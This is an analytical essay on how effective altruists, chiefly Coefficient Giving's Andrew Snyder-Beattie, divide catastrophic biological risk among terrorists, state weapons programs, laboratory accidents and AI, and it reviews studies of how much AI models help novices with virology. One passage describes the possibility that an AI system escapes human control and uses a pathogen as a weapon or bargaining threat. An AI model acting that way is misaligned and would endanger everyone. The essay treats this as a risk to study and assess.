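# How Open Philanthropy and effective altruists divide biosecurity effort between AI misuse, state weapons programs and laboratory accidents

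## Who is ranking the risks, and what they are comparing

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and professionals who explicitly compare causes to decide where their money and careers would do the most good. Many of its members give heavy weight to preventing human extinction, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. A small group in and around the movement has published estimates of whether a catastrophic pandemic would start with terrorists, a government weapons program, a laboratory mistake or an AI system.

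The main funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It says it picks causes by their importance, how little money others give them, and how much extra money could achieve (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its biosecurity work began five years before COVID-19, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads that program, was previously director of research at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, according to his page on Coefficient Giving's site.

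80,000 Hours advises people on which problems to spend a career on, and it rates pandemics among the most pressing. A footnote in its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* names Coefficient Giving as the organization's largest funder, so the two are not independent judges. Much of the argument takes place on the EA Forum, a public discussion site where both Snyder-Beattie and his critics post. Gregory Lewis, who wrote an earlier 80,000 Hours profile of the problem while at the Future of Humanity Institute, thanks Snyder-Beattie and another Coefficient Giving director, Claire Zabel, for their comments. These connections don't make the estimates wrong, but the estimates deserve less weight than the same number from people without such ties.

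### Three sizes of disaster

The subject is usually called global catastrophic biological risk. Lewis cites the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose working definition is a sudden, extraordinary disaster that governments and the private sector together could not control. This definition sets no minimum death toll. Open Philanthropy used a stricter test for global catastrophic risks in general, asking whether an event could permanently worsen humanity's future or end it. Lewis guesses that civilization comes under threat when about 10% of humanity dies. He therefore leaves out antibiotic resistance, despite the 100 million deaths over 35 years projected in one worst-case model.

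Writers shift between three thresholds of severity. The highest is existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The second is global catastrophe, which *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) defines as an event that kills more than 100 million people. The lowest covers anything smaller, meaning pandemics of the kind people have lived through, including COVID-19, which has about seven million recorded deaths and a true toll in the tens of millions.

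The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. A hundred million deaths is a little over 1% of today's population, but in a forecasting tournament discussed below, the word meant the death of 10%, or roughly 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million, so it reaches the smaller figure only at the top of that range. Snyder-Beattie thinks his ranking of sources would be fairly similar for any event above 100 million deaths, though he is less confident of it there than for existential catastrophe. Below 100 million, he would give nature more weight.

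### Five places a catastrophe could start

The rankings group disasters by who or what starts them. 80,000 Hours counts a pandemic as natural even if air travel or climate change contributed to it, provided nobody introduced the pathogen on purpose or let it out of a laboratory or clinic. A civilian accident is harm that well-meaning scientists cause by mistake. A state program is a government's biological weapons effort, including accidents and unauthorized releases as well as attacks. Non-state attackers are terrorists, cults and lone individuals. The last source is an AI system acting on its own.

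Some real cases are hard to classify. In 1977 an influenza strain appeared that mostly sickened young people and closely matched a strain from 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. 80,000 Hours reports that this is consistent with a faulty vaccine trial. If so, it was a civilian accident, because the trial's purpose was protective, regardless of who funded it. It would also show that an accident need not involve an engineered virus.

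In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory released anthrax spores over a town and killed about 60 people. 80,000 Hours lists the event among laboratory accidents. Snyder-Beattie would count it under state programs, and he expects most of the danger from states to come from accidents and unauthorized releases. The classification matters because laboratory accidents look rarer when military ones are counted elsewhere. People inside state programs were not always sure which category their work belonged to. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that many scientists at a large Soviet plague institute believed they were simply working to reduce the risk of plague.

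The standard example of a non-state attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five by 80,000 Hours' count. How an attack by an insider is classified depends on where the insider works. If an employee of a state weapons program stole a pathogen and released it, the event would count as an unauthorized release, in the state category, while the same act by a university employee would count as a non-state attack.

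Mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, could fall under almost any heading. Life's large molecules have a handedness, as gloves do. In every known organism, DNA is right-handed and proteins are built from left-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Immune systems evolved to recognize the usual forms and might miss the reversed ones. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie likened the result to living without an immune system. Animals and plants could also be infected, and the bacteria might persist in soil and dust, so avoiding other people would not be enough to prevent infection.

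Biology would also limit mirror bacteria, because they would depend largely on scarcer nutrients that have no handedness, and they could not pick up useful genes from their neighbors. Snyder-Beattie put the chance of catastrophe after a release at more than 10% but not more than 80%. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward such organisms, warned against making them. 80,000 Hours thinks they might become possible in less than a decade. An escape from a research laboratory would be a civilian accident, while a cult that released them would be a non-state attacker. Snyder-Beattie knows of no other well-intentioned project that could cause a catastrophe without malice.

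AI can enter this scheme in two ways. If an AI model answers technical questions for a small group planning an attack, people still form the intention and carry out the release, so the attack counts under non-state attackers, whom the AI has made more capable. Wiblin described the fear that dozens of people could do work that once took a Soviet program thousands of employees. A state program could get the same help. Listing "AI misuse" as a separate source beside "terrorists" would therefore count the same attack twice.

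80,000 Hours discusses the possibility that an AI system could escape human control and use a pathogen as a weapon or a bargaining threat. The scarcity of people who want mass death doesn't reduce this risk, because it requires no human attacker. Snyder-Beattie leaves AI actors out of his percentages for the human sources and says that AI actors might end up outweighing all the human sources combined.

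### Why nature comes last for extinction

The case for ranking nature last rests mainly on how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ from all natural causes, so the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be about one in ten, so they call higher rates unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000. These figures are upper limits, and they cover asteroids and volcanoes as well as disease.

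One might object that only a lucky species is around to do the sum. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this selection effect. In their simplest model it loosened the bounds by less than a factor of two, and it became severe only if a species needs a nearly fixed, very long time to become capable of science. A harder objection concerns whether the past still applies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, relay a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound ignores how old threats would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. The bound holds only for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, and a natural disease that spreads by airliner may not qualify. (Open Philanthropy helped to pay for this paper, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's *Author Correction* (2019) records.)

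A second argument is that natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and killing every host seldom helps them do so. Still, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Western Abenaki of North America, who had no immunity to European diseases and lost 98% of their people to them. Deliberate design could combine traits that natural selection tends to keep apart, and humans have no long record of surviving pathogens made that way.

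Snyder-Beattie concludes that more than 99% of the biological risk that could threaten extinction comes from technology. The best comparison with other people's estimates comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The medians below come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last column divides the natural figure by the sum of the two, which gives only a rough share.

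| Outcome by 2100 | Group | Natural pathogen | Engineered pathogen | Nature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | Superforecasters | 3.63% | 4% | 48% |
| | Biorisk experts | 8.14% | 10.25% | 44% |
| At least 10% dies | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.8% | 56% |
| | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 3% | 22% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 15% |
| | Biorisk experts | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

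The biorisk experts' extinction figures are consistent with Snyder-Beattie's 99%. The superforecasters also consider engineered pathogens the greater extinction risk, but they attribute about a seventh of the risk to natural ones, and they think natural pathogens are slightly more likely to cause a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Whether natural pathogens hardly matter therefore depends on the size of the disaster and, even for extinction, on which group is asked. The columns also classify pathogens by whether someone engineered them, not by who released them, so a leak like the one in 1977 would count as natural.

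Nobody in this debate dismisses nature as a source of smaller pandemics. *Global health 2050*, a report on premature death, counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie himself told Wiblin that the Center for Global Development, a think tank, had estimated a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years.

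### How large the total risk is

Estimates of the whole risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Outcome and period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Extinction through war or terrorism, per year | 0.00019% (about 0.02% a century) |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, next 100 years | about 3% |
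| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.012% |
| Tournament biorisk experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 1.01% |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Extinction within our lifetimes | 1–3% |

Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave his figure in his book *The Precipice* as a considered personal judgment. The 2017 number is the only one in the table that comes from a calculation. Casualties from terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people falls as *x* to the power −0.5. For five billion deaths, that gives 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one biological attack a year and suppose that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which yields 0.00014% a year. They add 0.00005% from a similar calculation for wars, in which they also assume that biological weapons would account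 for a tenth of the very worst. The terrorism calculation extrapolates from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills most of the species, and the two one-tenth shares are guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer the result for order-of-magnitude comparison only.

Snyder-Beattie's 2025 figure is 50 to 150 times his 2017 figure when the earlier one is converted to cover a century. The 2017 paper explains most of the gap, because its historical models leave out technology that puts advanced weapons within many people's reach, which he and Millett already called the primary source of future risk. The higher figure therefore depends on a judgment about the future that casualty records cannot confirm.

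The hundredfold gap over engineered extinction in the tournament is harder to interpret. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and eight of the original fourteen were graduate students. The organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. They said in a reply to Williams' post on the EA Forum that their experts probably worry more than typical biosecurity specialists. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The organizers did not ask for written reasons on the extinction questions because they feared spreading dangerous ideas, so nobody can check the reasoning behind the forecasts.

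The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero attacks by either states or non-state actors that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The later date may explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their forecasts for particular pathways, or may have been thinking of a pathway the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

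Track records do not show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-range risk.

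Secondhand ranges can also be misleading. 80,000 Hours gives the tournament's range for the risk of human extinction from pathogens as 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. The low end appears to be the superforecasters' figure for natural pathogens alone. Their total, including engineered pathogens, is about 1 in 8,000.

Because extinction is at stake, even the lowest of the rough estimates in the table can justify some spending, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued in 2017. The estimates can also help a donor decide whether biology deserves as much funding as some other cause, though their hundredfold disagreement makes them much less useful for that. They cannot be used to divide a biosecurity budget, because none of the totals separates terrorists from weapons programs or civilian laboratories. That division requires separate judgments about who would start a catastrophe, for which there is even less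 data. When a goal is as hard to measure as reducing the chance of catastrophic bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison than on formal cost-effectiveness calculations.

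## Why deliberate attack is ranked above laboratory accident

Snyder-Beattie has published the most explicit division of the risk. The estimates, which date from after the December 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, cover catastrophes that would kill a large fraction of humanity.

| Source of risk | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | 80% | 65–95% |
| State programs | 15% | 5–25% |
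| Civilian accidents | 5% | 1–10% |

He excludes AI systems as actors, though he expects human attackers to get substantial help from AI. He also warns that the split is based on "vibes and heuristics" and that nobody should take the numbers too literally.

The 5% for civilian accidents understates how much risk he expects from mistakes. He attributes more than 80% of the state risk, or more than 12 of its 15 points, to accidental or unauthorized releases. Adding the 5 points for civilian accidents brings the share that comes neither from terrorists nor from a government's decision to attack to more than 17% of the total. The low and high ends of his ranges give roughly 5% and 30%. Some of this share is still deliberate, because it includes unauthorized releases by insiders. A government's decision to attack accounts for less than 3 points.

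### Whether a catastrophe has to be designed

The low figure for civilian accidents depends on Snyder-Beattie's view that a doomsday pathogen would take malicious intent and a good deal of fine-tuning, so well-meaning scientists are unlikely to make one by mistake. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Lewis similarly argues that vast disasters are rare among all the bad things biology could do, so people are more likely to find a way to cause one by searching for it than by accident.

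Snyder-Beattie admits that mirror bacteria are the exception, but he believes recent efforts have greatly reduced the chance of anyone making them in good faith. He keeps the 5% mainly out of humility about dangers nobody has noticed yet.

That humility may not go far enough. Researchers had taken steps toward mirror cells before anyone published an in-depth analysis of the danger. Lewis had written in 2020 that engineering would open up areas of biology that evolution never explored, and that expecting only familiar dangers there would be optimistic. Mirror bacteria fit that description well. A single exception that was recognized late is a weak basis for capping civilian accidents at 10%.

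Snyder-Beattie argues that pathogens created in gain-of-function research, the more familiar worry, could not do much more damage than a natural pandemic, because the scientists are trying to imitate what a natural pathogen might become. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) offers some support in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, noting that a thousand-page risk assessment commissioned by the US government modeled no accident with more than 80 million deaths.

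Public-health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby reached a much higher worst case in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied a population of seven billion by the share of people infected in past flu pandemics (24–38%) and a fatality rate between 1% and 60%. They reported a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The "2 million" looks like a slip, because their later figures for expected deaths also fit a lower end near 20 million.

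At the upper end of the estimate, about a fifth of humanity would die, far more than in the 1918 influenza pandemic. That figure assumes an engineered strain would keep the 60% death rate recorded in human cases of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory made a bird flu that spread between ferrets, considers that unrealistic. He argues that mild human cases go unrecorded and that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby found little evidence that many cases had been missed. They added that all six ferrets infected through the air survived, but that a sample this small is compatible with a death rate of up to 46%.

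The claim about gain-of-function research holds up fairly well for extinction, since even the worst case leaves about four-fifths of humanity alive. It is much less secure for Lewis's threshold, which is the death of 10% of humanity.

### How many people would attack

The 80% given to non-state attackers assumes that some people want mass death. Snyder-Beattie believes that many individuals and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. He thinks bioterrorism has been rare and feeble mostly because it is technically hard.

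Toby Ord makes a more modest claim in *The Precipice*. He calls such people "mercifully rare" but argues that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them intends harm. His best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried and failed to weaponize anthrax.

Thorstad objects that the research record clearly shows Aum did not seek to destroy humanity. Even if it had, he says, that motive would not show that biotechnology will soon provide the means. He also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, which lists as one of the "myths" about synthetic biology that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. A commenter replied that Ord's estimate covers a century, and that nobody can have data on what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. That is true, but it is not a reason to choose Ord's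 3% over a much smaller number.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that attacks are extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. One explanation is that thousands of those graduates could cause a pandemic but hardly any want to. Another is that almost none of them could, in which case their restraint tells us very little about what they want.

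Experts disagree widely about how many people could carry out a biological attack. Second Thoughts reports estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, ranging from tens of thousands to fewer than a hundred if they must also have the expertise. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody in this group has attacked in 25 years. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. That limit is one attack per 250,000 person-years if 30,000 people are capable, but one per 830 person-years, or 300 times higher, if only 100 are.

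The record therefore cannot refute Snyder-Beattie's claim about motives, but it gives the claim little support either. His 80% figure is a forecast that many more people will become able to attack and that enough of them will want to.

### What states would do with such a weapon

State programs have been far larger than anything a terrorist group has built, so their 15% share needs explaining. Snyder-Beattie observes that most programs preferred weapons that don't spread from person to person, and that a contagious weapon could kill the attacker's own population. The preference only partly reassures him, because the Soviet Union worked on genetically engineered smallpox. He thinks a government's use of a catastrophic pathogen is about as likely as intentional nuclear use.

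Ord suggests that a state might seek a weapon that threatens everyone as a deterrent. Thorstad answers that nuclear weapons already deter, and can be aimed at chosen targets. Lewis adds that a weapon can hardly deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and states have hidden and denied their biological programs. He also cites historical modeling by Horowitz and Narang in which countries with nuclear weapons were less likely to pursue biological ones.

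None of this has stopped governments from running programs. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the US State Department believes Russia and North Korea have active offensive programs. Williams reports that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that experts would think seven countries had such programs by 2050, and the median biorisk expert predicted 10.5.

If governments build such weapons but seldom use them, accidents become the main danger. *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020), a blog essay, makes this argument with numbers. It starts from American government laboratories that recorded about one accidental infection per 100 person-years. At that rate, the Soviet program would have had 2,000 to 10,000 infections over its 200,000 to one million person-years, a range that depends on the staff count used. The defector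 Ken Alibek's memoir describes accidents at about that frequency, although the essay says the book may be unreliable.

No pandemic followed, partly because only smallpox and influenza, of the more than 30 agents that the program studied, could keep spreading from person to person. Smallpox escaped from an open-air test on the Aral Sea in 1971. It infected ten people and killed three, all unvaccinated, and the authorities vaccinated 50,000 people to contain it. The essay concludes that the Soviets wanted a new pandemic weapon but lacked the technology to make one. A modern program that succeeded, with the same safety record, would probably release its weapon by accident within a few decades. Judging by the nuclear record, each country would use such a weapon deliberately less than once in centuries.

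This argument depends on someone building such a program, and Snyder-Beattie admits that the absence of any engineered pandemic makes it less likely that a large program has secretly succeeded in recent decades. Deliberate use may also be worse than its low probability suggests. He concedes that it would probably coincide with nuclear war, and that the risk to humanity's survival may be highest when several catastrophes strike together.

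Lewis gives states a larger role, at least at first. He expected the risk to come mainly from sophisticated actors while a dangerous technique is new, because only they can use it. As it gets easier, smaller groups and then individuals can use it too, and he expected their share of the risk to grow because there are so many more of them. Snyder-Beattie's 80% makes sense if most of the danger comes late in that process. The tournament's superforecasters, looking only as far as 2050, expected 0.15 state attacks with over 100,000 deaths, compared with 0.038 by non-state actors. That threshold is far below the catastrophes Snyder-Beattie has in mind, but the forecast suggests that his ranking of attackers is not obvious for the next few decades.

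### How often laboratories leak

Laboratory accidents are at least well documented. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 250 reports describing 712 human infections between 2000 and 2024. The true number is certainly higher because, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents. The SARS virus has escaped from laboratories six times, including four times from one laboratory in Beijing. Travelers brought four cases of smallpox into Britain between 1963 and 1978, while three laboratory escapes there caused at least 80.

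Most such infections stop with the worker or a few contacts. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory works with a contagious new flu. They multiplied the infection rate at American facilities, four in 2,044 laboratory-years or about 0.2% a year, by a 5–60% chance that an infection with such a virus would spread out of control. Klotz (2019) counted at least fourteen institutions that had created airborne bird flu viruses. If all fourteen worked continuously, the combined risk would be about 0.14–1.4% a year, or 1–13% a decade.

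Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), reached a very different estimate for his own laboratory, where he expected an infection with onward spread less than once every 33 billion years. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate of fewer than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for better equipment and training, then reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. For onward spread, he divided by 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus would be less contagious in people.

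In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed almost every step of Fouchier's calculation. They argued that zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, close to their original figure, and that the tenfold safety factor is arbitrary. They also argued that Fouchier counts the effects of vaccines and prompt treatment twice, because many of the workers in the original data already had both, and that clinical evidence suggests these protections make a patient five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

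Lipsitch and Inglesby's best point is that Fouchier multiplies the protections as if each worked independently, when drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material believing it was harmless, and no precaution in the original laboratory could protect the people who received it. For that reason, Fouchier's 33-billion-year figure isn't credible. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge that their own estimate is rough, because the best laboratories may be safer than average and a strain that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

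A simpler method is to count past pandemics. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics*, an EA Forum post, counts the 1977 flu, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, as one accidental pandemic. It assumes that risky research grows by 2.5% a year and predicts 1.2 accidental pandemics in the decade from 2024, with a 56% chance of at least one. If COVID-19 also began with research, the prediction rises to 2.1 pandemics, with a 76% chance of at least one. The author thinks these figures are too high, partly because the model ignores safety improvements since the 1970s.

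US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and neither side has definitive evidence, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. The Review argues that the mere possibility of a laboratory leak should influence policy on gain-of-function research. Proof of a leak would nearly double the post's forecast and show that an accident can kill millions. It would be much weaker evidence that an accident could cause extinction, because COVID-19 was nowhere near that severe.

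Some effective altruists think the movement missed this danger. *Why did EA organizations fail…*, another forum post, calls a leak likely and argues that the case against gain-of-function (GOF) research was strong even without one. Lipsitch had published his warning in 2014 and spoke at an effective altruism event in Boston in 2017. Others on the forum are wary of simple remedies, and a comment on *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy* mocks the attitude that one could "just ban all GOF."

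The dispute over this research concerns attacks as well as accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted any risk assessment to include theft of a strain and misuse of published results. In Snyder-Beattie's scheme, a terrorist attack that used either would count toward the non-state share, even though civilian research had made the attack possible.

### Why the size of the disaster decides the ranking

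80,000 Hours says "We're not sure" whether accidents or attacks are worse. It considers a disastrous accident more likely than a mass attack, because most people mean well. But it expects attacks to do more harm, because an attacker can choose a worse pathogen, release it where it will spread fastest, and then make another. It guesses that severity matters more than frequency.

The paper's evidence comes from other technologies. Gun accidents kill many people, but it is hard to find one that killed more than five. Road accidents kill far more people than vehicle attacks do, yet attacks make up a disproportionate share of the incidents with many deaths. Aircraft accidents have killed more people in total than terrorist attacks using aircraft, but the deadliest single event was an attack.

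The comparison with guns and cars works only in part. They stop killing when the person using them stops, so intent largely determines the toll. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading whatever anyone intended, so a strain that escaped by accident could kill about as many people as the same strain released by a terrorist. The analogy is therefore stronger support for the claim that attackers would choose more dangerous pathogens than for the claim that they would release them more effectively. 80,000 Hours also observes that accidents with more than 10,000 deaths are very hard to find. The 1977 flu is one if it came from a vaccine trial, and no terrorist has come close to its toll with a biological weapon.

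Accidents may not even be more frequent than attacks. Tournament participants forecast how many laboratory escapes and biological attacks would kill at least 1,000 people each by 2050. According to Williams, the superforecasters' median forecasts were 0.68 escapes and two attacks, and the biorisk experts' were 0.5 escapes and 3.4 attacks. Both groups expected more attacks than history would suggest.

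Other estimates make accidents more likely than attacks. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate for the fourteen flu laboratories, a 0.14–1.4% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, ranges from about the same to nine times as high. The forum post's estimate of 1.2 accidental pandemics a decade is 80 times the GovAI rate. These sources count different things, and the GovAI figure leaves out organized groups, but they show that the ratio of accidents to attacks is very uncertain.

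Suppose accidents are 10 times as frequent as attacks, a figure invented for illustration. Attacks then rank higher only if an attack is more than 10 times as likely as an accident to exceed the chosen death toll.

| How much likelier an attack is to pass the threshold | Attacks' share of the risk | Accidents' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2/12, or 17% | 10/12, or 83% |
| 10 times | 10/20, or 50% | 10/20, or 50% |
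| 50 times | 50/60, or 83% | 10/60, or 17% |
| 160 times | 160/170, or 94% | 10/170, or 6% |

If a catastrophe means a million deaths, the ratio might be low, because an ordinary flu strain could kill that many people whether it was released deliberately or by accident. The ratio could be enormous for extinction if only a deliberately designed pathogen could kill everyone. Someone worried about another COVID-19 and someone worried about extinction could therefore agree on every fact and still rank attacks and accidents in opposite orders. The last row comes closest to Snyder-Beattie's figures, in which non-state attackers are 16 times as dangerous as civilian accidents. If accidents are 10 times as frequent as attacks, his figures require an attack to be 160 times as likely as an accident to cause a catastrophe. Nearly all of that difference must come from his claim that pathogens capable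 of causing one have to be designed.

Accidents in state weapons programs don't fit this trade-off. The scientists would have designed the pathogen to kill, as a terrorist would, but it could escape without anyone deciding to use it.

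## How far AI changes the ranking

Snyder-Beattie attributes 80% of the risk to non-state attackers because he thinks technical difficulty has held them back, and he expects AI to make the work easier. Biosecurity practitioners offer other reasons why attacks have been rare, and in the largest laboratory trial so far, AI helped beginners much less than forecasters had expected.

### Why so few people have attacked

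Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics, concedes in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that biological attacks by individuals and small groups have killed very few people. He thinks this record is misleading because it reflects terrorists, who use fear as a political tool. He worries more about people who sincerely believe the world would be better off without humans, perhaps for the sake of animals or to end suffering. They would see a small attack as pointless cruelty, so they would not attack until killing everyone became feasible. He expects a few of them to be capable and patient enough to work in secret for years. He imagined them consulting an open, uncensored equivalent of "GPT-6". OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 with safeguards.

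Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for Second Thoughts and heard more ordinary explanations. Biological weapons are hard to make and work badly as weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a contagious virus, and vaccinating one's own side first would be hard to hide. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera concludes that it doesn't yet much change the calculation for someone who wants to do harm. She acknowledges that automated laboratories, or economic upheaval that leaves more people disgruntled, could change it.

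Kaufman and Olvera disagree less than they seem to. A weapon that nobody can aim is useless to a group trying to win territory, but it would still suit someone who wants everybody dead. Olvera's explanation therefore fits ordinary terrorists well but hardly applies to Kaufman's misanthropes. But Kaufman's argument predicts no past attacks whether there are thousands of these misanthropes or none, and he doesn't estimate their number. His attackers would also already be highly capable, which doesn't fit the common picture of AI helping amateurs get weapons.

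Richard Moulange manages AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that few people intend to use biological weapons but insisted that some do. He cited Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of the research organization RAND, that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use such weapons strategically. Outsiders can't check those records, but they can more easily assess Moulange's other point, that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both made basic mistakes and that he thinks today's AI could help a group avoid some of them.

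### What AI does for a beginner

Many specialists used to find tacit knowledge reassuring. This is the know-how that people learn in the laboratory and can't get from a textbook. The nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure some of it. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems such as why an experiment has gone wrong. An answer earns credit only if it selects every correct option.

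Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to a 2025 EA Forum post, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, higher than any expert who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) puts that model at about 61% and GPT-6 Astra roughly three points lower. SecureBio saw no step change in ability, because GPT-6.2 Astra improved on virology but scored lower on molecular biology and very specialized knowledge. These scores come from a version with its biological filters off and leave out questions the model refused.

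Novices can use some of this knowledge to give better answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high as with the internet alone. AI made no clear difference on long-form virology questions.

The results in the laboratory were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the internet alone and the other half to use AI as well. The AI group could use Anthropic's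 Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

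The trial is weaker evidence than it looks because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, which the team added afterward, estimated AI's benefit on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one from mid-2025 models is unlikely.

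Beginners seem to have had trouble recognizing bad advice. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, so even the nine who finished had not shown they could do the work without that support.

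Skeptics on the EA Forum and elsewhere have a fair case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early research, called existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. The trial supports the skeptics on the narrower point that a model can score highly on a test without making a beginner competent. It is weaker evidence about current models, since the ones it used are more than a year old and GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 17 points higher than o3 on the virology test.

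### What forecasters made of the evidence

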